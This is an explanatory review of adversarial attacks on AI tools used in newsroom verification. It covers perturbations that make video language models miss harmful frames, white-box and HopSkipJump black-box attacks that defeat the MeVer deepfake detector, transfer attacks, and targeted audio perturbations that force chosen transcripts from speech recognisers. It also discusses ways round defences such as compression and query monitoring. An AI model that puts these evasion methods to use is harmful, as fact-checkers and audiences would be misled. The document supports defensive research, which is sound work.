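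Cao and colleagues attribute this to the sampler discarding the harmful frames. That explanation fits their measurements for AKS, a sampler that scores frames with BLIP, the model they had attacked. It fits less well for DKS, which uses CLIP. With DKS, the perturbation barely changed the relevance score (0.285 instead of 0.287) and removed no harmful frames from the sample. Yet the omission rate was 84% to 97%, depending on the language model, compared with 32% to 55% for plain insertion. The perturbation probably also makes the frames harder for the language model to interpret, in which case a better sampler would solve only part of the problem.

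These attacks depend on the perturbation reaching the model intact, but video files nearly always pass through a codec, and often through several. To save space, a codec discards fine detail within each frame and stores most frames only as differences from their neighbours. Discarding fine detail tends to remove a faint perturbation. If the perturbation also changes at random from frame to frame, the codec must either use more data to store the added differences or discard them. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues gave as one reason for inserting whole pictures that a codec would probably filter out a small perturbation but preserve a picture of a car.

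They did not measure the effect, but the follow-up did. Cao and colleagues used the same perturbation on every frame of the clip, so it did not flicker, and then processed the finished videos as an upload platform might. H.264 and H.265 are common video compression standards, and a higher CRF number means stronger compression. The AKS sampler passed up to four frames of each clip to the model.

| Processing after the attack | Omission rate | Harmful frames kept, of 4 |
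|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.72 |
| H.264, CRF 28 | 83% | 1.22 |
| H.265, CRF 28 | 82% | 1.28 |
| H.264, CRF 32 | 77% | 1.52 |
| Reduction to 360 lines | 46% | 1.85 |

Compression alone weakened the attack, but most of its effect remained. Reducing the picture size weakened it much more, because resizing averages neighbouring pixels and the perturbation depends on exact differences between them.

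Cao and colleagues' own figures count against their conclusion that even this reduction leaves most of the ranking corrupted. In their other counts with AKS, unperturbed clips kept an average of 1.69 frames, fewer than the 1.85 here. Plain insertion with this sampler also led to omission rates of 21% to 39%, depending on the language model, so 46% is not far above what an attacker could achieve without perturbation. The comparison is rough because the table has no unperturbed row. They note that an attacker could allow for resizing when computing the perturbation, but they have not tried it.

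In a newsroom, the attack's success depends heavily on whether the language model reads the original upload or the small preview copy that many systems make of every incoming file. Making the preview involves the kind of processing that weakened this attack most. In the original upload, the perturbation has to survive only the phone's and the platform's compression. An inserted clip without a perturbation survives in both cases.

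Other work also suggests that large, visible changes work better than faint ones. *VidDoS* (2026) describes an attack that makes video language models generate extremely long answers. The harm is delay and wasted computing time rather than a false description. Faint perturbations that differed from frame to frame had negligible effect, which the paper attributes to the models averaging information over time and smoothing out fine detail. A concentrated patch in one part of the picture was effective, including on videos from another collection.

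An attacker may also want footage to be found. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) describes perturbations that raise a video's ranking when people search a collection with text queries. In an archive, this would put irrelevant or misleading clips near the top of the results. The attack held up better against JPEG compression and shuffled frames than two older methods did, by 7 to 10 percentage points. JPEG compresses each frame separately, so it is only a partial substitute for a video codec.

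### Commercial models and long recordings

Evidence on commercial video language models is sparse. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) reports small effects from pixel perturbations, 11.1% on Gemini-2.0-Flash and 5.9% on GPT-4.1-Mini, and calls these models more robust than the open ones. Both models have since been superseded, and neither figure is an omission rate, so they can't be compared with the results above. They do suggest that faint perturbations are much less effective against a model whose weights the attacker can't read.

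The simpler attacks remain untested on such products. Cao and colleagues left this testing for future work, though they noted that Gemini 1.5 Pro took 16 evenly spaced frames per video, according to Google's technical report. In the follow-up they excluded commercial models because these had no prompt-guided sampler to attack. That justifies not testing the perturbation, but inserting a visible clip requires no knowledge of the sampler and would have been easy to try. The results would matter to broadcasters moving from Google's old tagging service to Gemini.

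The newest open models also sample more densely than the tests allowed. Qwen3-VL, one of the six models in the follow-up, normally reads up to 2,048 evenly spaced frames. This leaves no selection step to attack, so Cao and colleagues replaced its sampler with ones that kept only 32 frames, a common default. Its omission rates therefore apply to a restricted version of the model. At its normal limit, it could read about 17 frames a second from a two-minute video, which would include many frames from a four-second clip. It might still not report the clip, since models often ignored frames they had received.

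Long recordings bring back the original sampling problem. If a model takes 16 frames from a one-hour programme, they are about four minutes apart, and it has less than a 2% chance of sampling a given four-second clip. Cao and colleagues simulated sampling 32 frames and found that any segment shorter than 3.6 minutes, which could be a whole news report, would appear in at most two of them. They did not test models designed for long video, some of which read far more frames, but the result is worrying even without an attacker. A summary of an hour-long debate could miss a brief disturbance in the hall because no sampled frame showed it.

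Prompt-guided sampling suits long recordings better because it can search many candidate frames and pass on only a few. It also gives an outsider some influence over which frames the model receives, since the selection depends on the pixels of the uploaded file. This differs from an attack that uses on-screen text as an instruction, where the attacker wants the model to process the frame. Cao and colleagues suggest running a second, unrelated check on a random selection of the discarded frames. This would catch some of what the sampler rejects, but it would use some of the computing time that sampling is supposed to save.

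## Deepfake detection in a newsroom tool: the Deutsche Welle test

A deepfake detector has a narrower task than a video language model, since it only estimates the likelihood that someone has manipulated a picture. A fairly full public record of one attack on a detector meant for journalists comes from AI4Media, an EU-funded research project. As part of the project, Germany's international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle, wanted to know how the detector would hold up against attempts to fool it.

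The Greek research centre CERTH built the detector, called MeVer, and IBM Research in Dublin supplied the attack software. Deutsche Welle set the requirements and worked with the Athens Technology Centre (ATC), its partner in Truly Media, a platform on which fact-checkers collect and verify online material. According to AI4Media's *Eight new AI services to support future media verification work* (2024), the partners installed the detector in a "lab version" of the platform, so the evaluation concerns a test installation.

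### From a link to a percentage

In *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service*, Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2022) describe a service that downloads a video from a link the user submits, splits it into shots and looks for faces in up to 64 frames of each shot. It groups similar faces, so that each group should contain one person, and scales every face to 300 by 300 pixels. Five neural networks then estimate whether each face is fake, and the service averages their estimates. Four of the five use the same underlying image network, so they may well share weaknesses.

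The service averages the scores within each group of faces, then takes the highest group score in each shot and the highest shot score in the video. This makes hiding a deepfake harder than discrediting a genuine video, because the attacker has to lower the score of every manipulated face in every shot rather than push one person's score above 50% in one shot. Halimi, Holohan and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate toolset for robust, explainable, fair, and privacy-preserving AI*, take attempts to discredit genuine videos seriously, since an attacker might want a platform to remove innocent footage or ban the account that posted it.

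The detector, MeVer, made frequent errors even before anyone attacked it. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes and the share of genuine videos that it labels correctly. Guessing gives 50%, and so does labelling everything genuine. MeVer scored 82.8% on CelebDF-V2, a collection of celebrity interviews with swapped faces, and 84.9% on WildDeepFake, which contains deepfakes from video-sharing sites. One of its five networks had been trained on WildDeepFake, which probably helped. On FaceForensics++, an older research collection, MeVer scored 70.3%. It did worst there on videos that changed a person's expression instead of swapping the face, scoring little better than guessing (58% and 59% for the two methods in the collection).

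### The seven steps of the evaluation

Gray (2023), in *DW Innovation*, divides the work into seven steps. The partners checked that IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection of attacks and defences, was compatible with the detector, then built it into the detector's processing chain. They ran a white-box attack, then a black-box attack, and tested defences. The other two steps produced a model card, which sets out a model's purpose, test results and limits in technical language, and a guide for managers to the detector's resilience.

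Gray's account gives no figures. The project's technical publications do, but CERTH-ITI's public *Model Card* (2022), dated February, includes the white-box results and not those of the later black-box attack. A newsroom that relied on this version would learn about an attack that requires the detector's private weights, but not about black-box attacks, which Halimi and colleagues consider far more likely.

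### The white-box attack

The researchers used projected gradient descent, the repeated gradient-sign method described earlier, with at most five steps per frame and full access to all five networks. In every attack, they tried to make the detector label a video genuine. They ran the attack three times with a perturbation limit of 0.2, measuring the perturbation as the sum of all changes in one run, the Euclidean norm in another and the maximum norm in the third. The table gives balanced accuracy.

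| Collection | No attack | Sum of changes | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 70.3% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 50.5% |
| CelebDF-V2 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| WildDeepFake | 84.9% | 84.9% | 63.0% | 50.0% |

The three attacks differ mainly in how much change they allow, so the unchanged scores under "sum of changes" are not evidence of resistance. A face has 300 × 300 × 3 = 270,000 colour values, and a total change of 0.2 shared among them is a negligible change to the image. The maximum norm allows every value to change by 0.2. The Euclidean size of that perturbation can reach 0.2 × √270,000 ≈ 104, about 520 times the limit in the Euclidean test.

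The Euclidean attack, by contrast, made very small changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the attack spreads its changes evenly, each value shifts by about a tenth of one brightness level. Yet this lowered the detector's score on WildDeepFake by 22 percentage points. Like the change to the panda, this one is too small to be preserved in an ordinary image file, but it shows how sensitive the networks are.

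The maximum-norm attack reduced the detector to chance at telling fakes from genuine videos. Baxevanakis and colleagues report that the attack left traces visible to the naked eye. Halimi and colleagues later wrote that projected gradient descent had left "little to no indication" of an attack, which fits the weaker settings better than the maximum-norm one. Because of these results, CERTH kept the code and weights private and gave access only to trusted partners.

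### How an attacker can learn from labels alone

Someone who can submit files to a detector and read its results can attack it even if its weights are private. For this case, Halimi and colleagues chose HopSkipJump, which needs only the detector's label, genuine or fake, and not the percentage it displays.

A detector with two labels divides all possible images into two regions, separated by a decision boundary of images that score exactly 50%. An attacker who has the detector's weights can calculate the direction to the boundary from any image. HopSkipJump works without the weights and estimates that direction from the detector's yes-or-no answers to a long series of queries.

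The attack begins with an image that already has the wrong label, however distorted, and moves it towards the original until the label changes. By halving the remaining interval with each query, it locates the crossing point to within a thousandth of the starting distance in ten queries. At that point, very small random changes can put the image on either side of the boundary. A single answer gives almost no information, but averaging many gives an approximate direction away from the boundary, much like the gradient that a white-box attacker computes directly. The attack moves the image a little in that direction, then back towards the original until it meets the boundary again, and repeats. The image gradually becomes more like the original while keeping the wrong label.

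The result usually lies just beyond the boundary, because crossing it is enough for the attack to succeed. This helps explain some puzzling figures in the evaluation.

### What HopSkipJump did to the detector

Halimi and colleagues ran the attack on video frames from the same three collections and fed each altered frame directly back to the networks. The table shows their results for whole videos, including the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine video. Unlike balanced accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

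| Collection and measure | No attack | HopSkipJump | With JPEG compression | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF-V2, balanced accuracy | 80.6% | 25.3% | 50% | 50% |
| CelebDF-V2, AUC | 91.7% | 21.2% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| FaceForensics++, balanced accuracy | 69.6% | 32.6% | 50% | 50% |
| FaceForensics++, AUC | 74.6% | 28.3% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| WildDeepFake, balanced accuracy | 81.4% | 24.8% | 50% | not tested |
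| WildDeepFake, AUC | 90.8% | 13.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

It may look as though HopSkipJump, with 25%, did more damage than the white-box attack, with 50%. But the two attacks had different aims. The white-box attack only tried to make videos look genuine, so it could never push balanced accuracy much below 50%, because the genuine videos kept their correct label. HopSkipJump tried to reverse every verdict, including the wrong ones. If it reverses a share s of all verdicts, equally often for right and wrong ones, then a balanced accuracy of b becomes

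b′ = b − s(2b − 1)

For CelebDF-V2, 0.253 = 0.806 − 0.613s, where s is the share of verdicts the attack reversed, so s is about 90%. The same calculation gives 94% for FaceForensics++ and 90% for WildDeepFake.

Averaging over frames seems to have helped the attacker, although it normally makes a detector steadier. When most frames of a face are misclassified, the average is wrong too. Under attack, balanced accuracy on single frames from CelebDF-V2 was 35.4%, ten points higher than on whole videos.

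Halimi and colleagues don't state the scale of their colour values, so nobody can tell whether the altered videos would still have passed as normal footage. More than half of the attacks on single images succeeded within a Euclidean distance of 120, which is a typical change of 0.23 per value over 270,000 colour values. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that is 59 of the 256 brightness levels, which anyone would notice. If it runs from 0 to 255, the change would be too small to store.

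The test also gave the attacker more access to the detector than an outside user would have. Generating 32 altered frames took about 80 seconds, or 2.5 seconds each. At the detector's normal speed of 9 to 14 milliseconds per frame, that is enough time for roughly 200 predictions per altered frame, so a shot with 64 sampled frames would need more than 10,000. An outsider with a user account has to submit a link and wait for the service to download and process the file. The researchers queried the networks directly, and their changes did not have to withstand video compression. The attack shows that the detector can be fooled without leaked weights, but it is weaker evidence that someone could do this through Truly Media.

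### JPEG compression and smoothing

Both defences process each frame before the networks receive it. JPEG compression discards abrupt changes in brightness and colour that people barely notice. Spatial smoothing replaces each colour value with the median of its neighbours, which blurs the picture slightly. Each defence added about 1 to 7 milliseconds per frame.

On unaltered videos, JPEG compression lowered balanced accuracy by about three points on FaceForensics++ and raised it slightly on the other two collections. Smoothing lowered it more, by nearly 11 points on CelebDF-V2 and 9 on FaceForensics++. Traces of a face swap can be as fine as an adversarial perturbation, so smoothing that removes the perturbation may also remove the traces.

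With either defence in place, the detector's balanced accuracy under attack rose from 25% to exactly 50%, but Halimi and colleagues found that this was because it labelled every video genuine. It therefore caught no deepfakes and was useless to a fact-checker looking for them.

The AUC suggests that the defences preserved more than this. With JPEG compression it returned to within about three points of its normal value in all three collections, so fakes still mostly scored higher than genuine videos, though both stayed below 50%. A likely explanation is the way HopSkipJump works. It would leave the altered fakes just below 50%, while the genuine videos, which it now failed to turn into "fakes", kept much lower scores. Halimi and colleagues suspect instead that parts of the perturbation survived and that the defences removed features the detector needs. For JPEG compression, the second half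 of that explanation is hard to reconcile with the detector's normal performance on compressed but unattacked videos. Scores for individual videos would settle the question, but the publication has only averages.

If the near-threshold explanation is right, lowering the threshold to 40% might catch many of these fakes. It would not help for long against an attacker who can keep querying the detector, because HopSkipJump would search for the new boundary. The attack ran with the defences in place, so it could search for changes that survived compression even if the attacker didn't know the frames were being compressed. Finding them took longer, up to 500 seconds instead of 80 for a batch of 32 frames.

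Halimi and colleagues also propose monitoring queries. HopSkipJump submits many nearly identical images, so a server could flag users who do this. They estimate that rejecting consecutive queries closer together than the distance of 120 might stop about half of the successful attacks, but warn that it could also reject legitimate queries. That risk is considerable in a newsroom, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and several fact-checkers may submit different copies of the same viral clip within an hour.

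### Attacks that need no queries

An attacker who can't query the detector has to rely on transfer. Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid's 2020 paper *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* was an early demonstration of attacks on deepfake detectors and is a standard reference. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) argue in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* that attacks requiring thousands of queries are often impractical and that transfer is the realistic threat.

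They tested it with five published detectors and two of the collections above. No colour value could change by more than 9/255. They used the gradient-sign step, projected gradient descent and FPBA, which attacks both a picture's pixels and its frequency content (how its brightness varies over short and long distances). They created the perturbations using either the target detector or one of the other four. The table shows the share of altered images that the detectors got wrong.

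| Attack and training of the detectors | Same detector, FaceForensics++ | Other detector, FaceForensics++ | Same detector, CelebDF-V2 | Other detector, CelebDF-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ordinary training | 99.6% | 89.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| Gradient-sign step, ordinary training | 71.7% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| FPBA, ordinary training | 85.8% | 59.9% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
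| Average of all three, ordinary training | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53% | 55.8% |
| Average of all three, adversarial training with all attacks and detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The 89.8% is the worrying figure because it means that someone who downloads a public detector and prepares a fake against it has a good chance of fooling a different detector, at least if both were trained on the same kind of material. This undermines the protection that CERTH sought by keeping its weights private.

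The results for CelebDF-V2 mean less than Serrano and colleagues suggest. They conclude that attackers don't need access to data like the defender's, but all the detectors in their experiment were trained on FaceForensics++, including those used to prepare the perturbations. Only the test images came from elsewhere. Their success rate also counts every altered image that a detector gets wrong, even if the detector would have been wrong without the attack. A detector that guessed at random would therefore produce a "success rate" of 50%. The detectors were already much weaker on CelebDF-V2 before the attacks, with an AUC of 79.8% instead of 95.4%, so some of the attacks may have contributed very little there.

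Adversarial training worked very well on familiar material and hardly changed performance on unaltered images. On the unfamiliar CelebDF-V2 dataset, however, the hardened detectors made as many mistakes under attack as the ordinary ones, or slightly more. When Serrano and colleagues left projected gradient descent out of the training and then attacked with it, the error rate on CelebDF-V2 for perturbations from other detectors was 72.9%, compared with 66.7% for detectors with no hardening. Newsrooms are closer to this unfamiliar case because they receive material from many different cameras, apps and forgery tools.

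Results from public contests agree with these transfer results. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025) invited teams to alter synthetic images so that several classifiers, some of them kept hidden, would accept the images as real. Thirteen teams took part, with 16 sets of high- and low-quality images. The score combined attack success with structural similarity, a measure of how closely the altered picture resembles the original, where 1 means identical. The top three teams scored 2,740, 2,709 and 2,679. Their similarity values ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, and at the lower end a viewer might well see a difference if the two pictures were side by side. But someone who posts a deepfake doesn't supply the original, so a visible difference limits an attacker less than it might seem.

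Commercial detectors are seldom tested this way in public. Researchers have tested one prominent product alongside four research models, but on recognising wholly AI-generated images rather than finding swapped faces. In other experiments on AI-generated images, most attacks still worked after the loss of quality caused by uploading to social media. Serrano and colleagues left media compression for later work, and the Deutsche Welle evaluation used compression only as a defence. It is still largely unknown how well a perturbation added to a deepfake video works by the time the video reaches a newsroom.

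### Pixel traces or meaning

Many detectors look for traces that viewers wouldn't notice. Of the five that Serrano and colleagues attacked, SRM examines the fine noise that forgery software leaves behind, and SPSL looks for frequency distortions caused by enlarging and blending a face. Such faint signals are easy to disturb. An alternative is to check what the picture shows for errors, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, an earring that changes between frames, or a reflection that doesn't match the room. A perturbation of a few brightness levels can't hide such an error, so an attacker has to repair the picture itself.

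Some evidence supports this view. FPBA was especially effective against detectors that rely on frequencies. Even after training on all three attacks and all five detectors, SPSL got 21.4% of the FPBA images wrong, compared with 2% to 9% for the others. Researchers have also reported that a detector built on a model that represents an image's meaning was less susceptible to black-box perturbations than leading conventional detectors.

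A model that judges meaning still takes pixels as its input. The relevance scorer that Cao and colleagues attacked also judged meaning, and a faint perturbation misled it. Attackers can work at the level of meaning too. Battiato and colleagues found that changes to an image's latent representation, the compressed description from which a generator produces the picture, worked better than changes to pixels. These attacks alter features of the picture coherently instead of adding noise. A good face swap may also contain no error of meaning. If a forger puts a politician's face on a body double in a plausible room, faint traces of blending may be the only evidence in the file.

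Using both kinds of detector together is reasonable, because an attack that removes pixel traces won't correct a wrong shadow. This would make the attacker's job harder, but a general-purpose language model can't be relied on to judge meaning unaided, because the video language models described earlier missed violent scenes that filled the whole frame.

### Synthetic speech

MeVer cannot detect a forged voice because it doesn't analyse sound. Its model card lists detecting audio manipulation among the tasks it cannot perform. A genuine interview with a cloned voice laid over it could therefore receive a low score, which would be correct for the images alone.

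Attackers can use the same methods on detectors of synthetic speech. Such a detector can convert a recording into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how strong each frequency band is at each moment. This grid is as vulnerable to gradient attacks as an image, but the attacker must also turn the altered spectrogram back into sound that nobody finds suspicious.

*When Voices Deceive* (2025) reports tests of several speech detectors against three attacks, including the gradient-sign step and a version of projected gradient descent. It criticises the usual practice of reporting the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly accepts the same share of fakes as it wrongly rejects of genuine recordings. This figure doesn't show whether an attack makes cloned voices pass as real or makes real voices look cloned. Both kinds of attack could raise it by the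 same amount, but the first may put a forged statement on air, while the second may lead an editor to drop an authentic leak.

AUC has another practical weakness because it assumes that somebody adjusts the threshold after the attack, which a newsroom with a fixed threshold doesn't do. Under the HopSkipJump attack with JPEG compression, MeVer had a nearly normal AUC but caught no deepfakes at its actual threshold.

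### The fact-checker's part

Gray emphasises that the detector only assists the analyst, who makes the final decision. Akis Papadopoulos of CERTH likewise told the European Commission that such tools were a "first line of defence" and no replacement for human judgement. Truly Media shows users a score for each face and for the whole video. According to DW Innovation's *AI in Media Tools*, ATC built a short guide into the platform that explains how to interpret the scores and why the detector makes mistakes.

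An analyst can make checks that no perturbation affects, such as phoning whoever posted the clip, looking for other recordings of the same event, or comparing the street with satellite pictures. Inspecting the clip by eye is less useful when the perturbation is faint, although the strongest white-box attack on MeVer did leave visible traces.

Nobody investigates every clip this thoroughly, and the detector's score may well determine which ones get the attention. Suppose that a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, 20 of them deepfakes, and that the detector recognises 80% of fakes and 80% of genuine clips. It flags 16 deepfakes and 196 genuine clips, so only about one flag in 13 is correct, and analysts will get used to dismissing flags. Now suppose that all 20 forgers use attacks that evade the detector. The number of flags drops from 212 to 196, and none of the flagged clips is a deepfake. A drop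 that small could easily be chance, so the analysts have no particular reason to suspect anything.

Human review helps against an attack that lowers a deepfake's score only if analysts don't treat a low score as clearance. An analyst who phones the source regardless of the score loses nothing when the detector fails, but one who skips the call because the screen shows 12% is worse off than with no detector. An attack that makes genuine footage look fake does less lasting harm when people make the decision, because a careful check can clear the clip. During breaking news, though, the delay alone may keep it off the air.

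CERTH's detection service has remained in newsroom tools since the evaluation. *vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media* (Tsabouraki, 2025) lists CERTH's deepfake video detection among the functions the platform gained from vera.ai, a later European project. EBU's *And that's a wrap!* (2025) describes a browser plug-in for verification, with a deepfake video detector that estimates the probability of face swapping or transferred facial movements. The networks behind these tools may have changed since 2023. If so, the HopSkipJump figures no longer apply to them. A newsroom choosing a detector would need results for the version it will install, at the threshold it intends to use and on files that have been through its own upload system.

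## Speech-to-text: the first attacks that forced a chosen transcript

In 2017 researchers could make a speech recogniser output nonsense, but not a sentence of their choice. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked a network similar to DeepSpeech 2, which turns sound directly into letters. Their method, also called Houdini, replaced the training loss with one tied more closely to the word error rate. Under the tightest of four limits on the perturbation, it caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack that used the training loss.

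They had much less control over the network's incorrect output. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", they targeted "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded quite different from the original, the transcript was wrong but did not resemble the target. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech systems than on the vision systems they had also tested.

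Cisse and colleagues also ran a listening test. Each person heard the original and altered versions of a clip, then heard one of them again and had to say which it was. They report that listeners could distinguish 53.73% of the altered clips, where guessing gives 50%, and call the difference statistically insignificant. That is correct if the percentage is of the 100 clips. If it is of the individual judgements, which numbered at least 900, the result is about 2.2 standard errors above chance, and some listeners probably did hear a difference.

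Preprocessing looked like a second obstacle. Most recognisers of the time first reduced each slice of sound to a few numbers that mimic the ear's sensitivity. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, saw no efficient way to compute a gradient through this step. They instead made random changes to clips, then kept and recombined those that scored best, which required only the model's output scores. The attack succeeded in 87% of attempts, but the model only sorted one-second clips into single words such as "yes" and "stop". Listeners still heard the original word in 89% of cases and the target word in 0.6%. They heard something else in the rest, but without a test on unaltered clips it is unclear how much of that the perturbation caused.

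Carlini and Wagner overcame both obstacles in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They computed the gradient through the preprocessing and the network together, back to the individual audio samples, and made Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech output whatever phrase they chose.

### Summing over alignments

DeepSpeech does not output a score for a whole sentence, so an attacker cannot raise one directly, as they could an image classifier's score for "bridge". It divides the sound into 50 frames a second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank, which stands for no letter. A decoder then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks. With the blank written as a dash, "nn-o" and "n-oo" both become "no". Double letters need a blank between them, or "see" would turn into "se".

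Many of these frame-by-frame sequences, called alignments, therefore give the same text. DeepSpeech's training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all of them. For a text t and a recording x,

P(t | x) = Σ over all alignments π of t of [ p₁(π₁) × p₂(π₂) × … ]

loss = −log P(t | x)

where pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that frame i gives to the character that the alignment puts there.

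Suppose somebody says "on", the clip has only three frames, and the attacker wants the transcript "no". The network gives these probabilities:

| Frame | n | o | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

There are 27 possible alignments, and five of them give "no":

| Alignment | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| n n o | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.003 |
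| n o o | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.003 |
| – n o | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.006 |
| n – o | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.004 |
| n o – | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.006 |

The probabilities of the alignments of "no" add up to 0.022, which gives a loss of 3.8 using natural logarithms. The five alignments of "on" add up to 0.574, so the decoder writes "on". If a perturbation swapped the values for n and o in the first and third frames, the two totals would also swap, and the loss for "no" would fall to about 0.56.

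Five seconds of audio has 250 frames and too many possible alignments to list, but a standard algorithm can sum over them without listing each one. The attacker also doesn't have to decide in advance which frame each letter should occupy.

A single gradient-sign step, often enough to fool an image model, could not force a chosen transcript. Carlini and Wagner found that one long step reduced the loss at first but then stalled well short of the target phrase, which they attributed to the non-linear preprocessing and the many repeated steps inside the network. A single step could still cause arbitrary transcription errors.

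### What the 100% success rate covered

Carlini and Wagner measured how loud a perturbation δ was by comparing its largest sample with the largest in the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀( max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ| )

At −20 decibels (dB), the perturbation's peak is a tenth as high as the recording's. The attack started with a generous limit on this peak and lowered the limit each time it found a perturbation that produced the target phrase, until it could find no solution.

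Their test used 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings, with ten randomly chosen wrong transcripts as targets for each. All 1,000 attempts produced the exact target transcript. The perturbation's mean loudness was −31 dB relative to the recording, which means its peak amplitude was 2.8% of the recording's.

This 100% success rate isn't comparable with success rates for images at a fixed limit ε, because the perturbation in each attempt could be as loud as necessary. The 95% range of loudness ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, or from 0.6% to 18% of the recording's peak. The share of attempts that succeeded below a fixed loudness, such as −30 dB, would be a fairer comparison, but Carlini and Wagner give only the mean and the range. They call the perturbation nearly inaudible and invite readers to listen to examples, but report no listening test.

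A refined loss function reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB, but the attack was then reliable only against a simple decoder that picks the most likely character in each frame. A beam-search decoder, which compares several candidate texts, often produced a transcript close to the target but not identical.

Some goals needed louder perturbations than others. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence took a perturbation of −20 dB on average, and making it output the maximum of 50 letters a second took −18 dB. Erasing speech was easiest, as a perturbation below −45 dB could make DeepSpeech return an empty transcript for any phrase.

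Carlini and Wagner's attack was white-box and took about an hour on one graphics card for a single clip. They fed the audio files to the recogniser digitally, and none of their examples worked when played through a loudspeaker. Adding random noise too faint to disturb ordinary transcription also made the attack fail. They could make a perturbation that survived such noise, but it was about 10 dB louder, and one that survived MP3 compression was about 15 dB louder.

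### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression saves space by discarding detail masked in this way, and an attacker can put a perturbation at frequencies where louder sounds hide it.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, kept the perturbation below or close to the hearing thresholds used in the MP3 standard. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that they also found in the software of an Amazon Echo. Kaldi uses a neural network to estimate which speech sounds are present and an older statistical method, the hidden Markov model, to help assemble them into words. The researchers first worked out how to line up the target words with the sounds already in the recording. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of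 cases, and altering a ten-second clip took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. Like Carlini and Wagner, they had full access to the model and fed the audio in directly.

In the first part of their listening study, people wrote down what they heard. They understood the original words as well as before, and nobody made out the hidden ones. In the second part, listeners rated sound quality, and using the hearing thresholds greatly improved the ratings. The first result is strong evidence that the hidden sentence is unintelligible, but listeners may still notice noise.

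Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, aimed to remove the noise as well. They acknowledged that people could hear the perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack, although one of them was Carlini himself. They first found a small perturbation that produced the target, then dropped the limit on its peak and penalised only what a listener might hear:

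penalty = average over frequencies k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

Here p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ(k) is the level below which the recording masks it. The perturbation can therefore be fairly strong during a loud vowel but must be almost silent during a pause.

The recogniser, Lingvo, has an encoder and a decoder linked by attention, which lets the decoder draw on different parts of the sound as it produces the transcript. Qin and colleagues achieved a 100% success rate with complete sentences and describe the result as "effectively imperceptible", based on a human study. The attacks of 2018 and 2019 covered three quite different designs, so the weakness did not come from the CTC loss.

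### Playing it through a loudspeaker

Loudspeakers, echoes and microphones all change a sound, so a delicate perturbation may not survive them. *CommanderSong* (2018) describes songs with hidden commands for voice assistants, which Kaldi still recognised when the songs were played through a loudspeaker. The songs could also spread the commands through YouTube and radio. If a radio station played one, the target would be its listeners' phones, which might act on the command, rather than the station itself. According to Qin and colleagues, hiding the commands changed the music significantly.

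*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, gives the range of this attack as about 1.5 metres. It also lists a 2018 attack by Yakura and Sakuma that had a range of half a metre and took 18 hours to compute. That attack worked for phrases of two or three words, and Qin and colleagues report that in one case the perturbation was louder than the original sound.

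A more systematic approach is to simulate many rooms while computing the perturbation, so that it doesn't depend on one room's echoes. Qin and colleagues did this but tested the result only in simulated rooms, and found that making the perturbation more robust also made it easier to hear. *Imperio* (2019) reports success against Kaldi in real rooms whose acoustics the attackers didn't know, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. By 2020, the Devil's Whisper attack could target commercial devices without access to the models' weights. Abdullah and colleagues' survey lists it as needing about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours of computing, with a range of up to two metres.

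This line of work matters less for captions than for voice assistants, because an uploaded clip reaches the recogniser as a file. An attacker needs a loudspeaker only if they can't supply the recording, for example at a press conference that someone else is filming. They would then have to be near the microphone, and most of these attacks only alter a recording that already exists.

### Transfer from one recogniser to another

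Abdullah and colleagues found that targeted attacks on speech-to-text models almost never transferred from one model to another, although attacks on image models often do. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings with the same settings, changing only the random starting values. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method on 98 clips that every copy transcribed correctly, with 11 target phrases such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 adversarial examples produced its target phrase on another copy, and the phrase wasn't among the ten most likely transcripts either.

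The researchers repeated the test with copies that shared the same starting values, and again no examples transferred. They attribute this to graphics cards, which do calculations in an order that varies slightly, so two identical training runs produce different networks. None of the nearly 240,000 examples made with projected gradient descent transferred either, although the researchers had chosen ones that the first model transcribed with high confidence.

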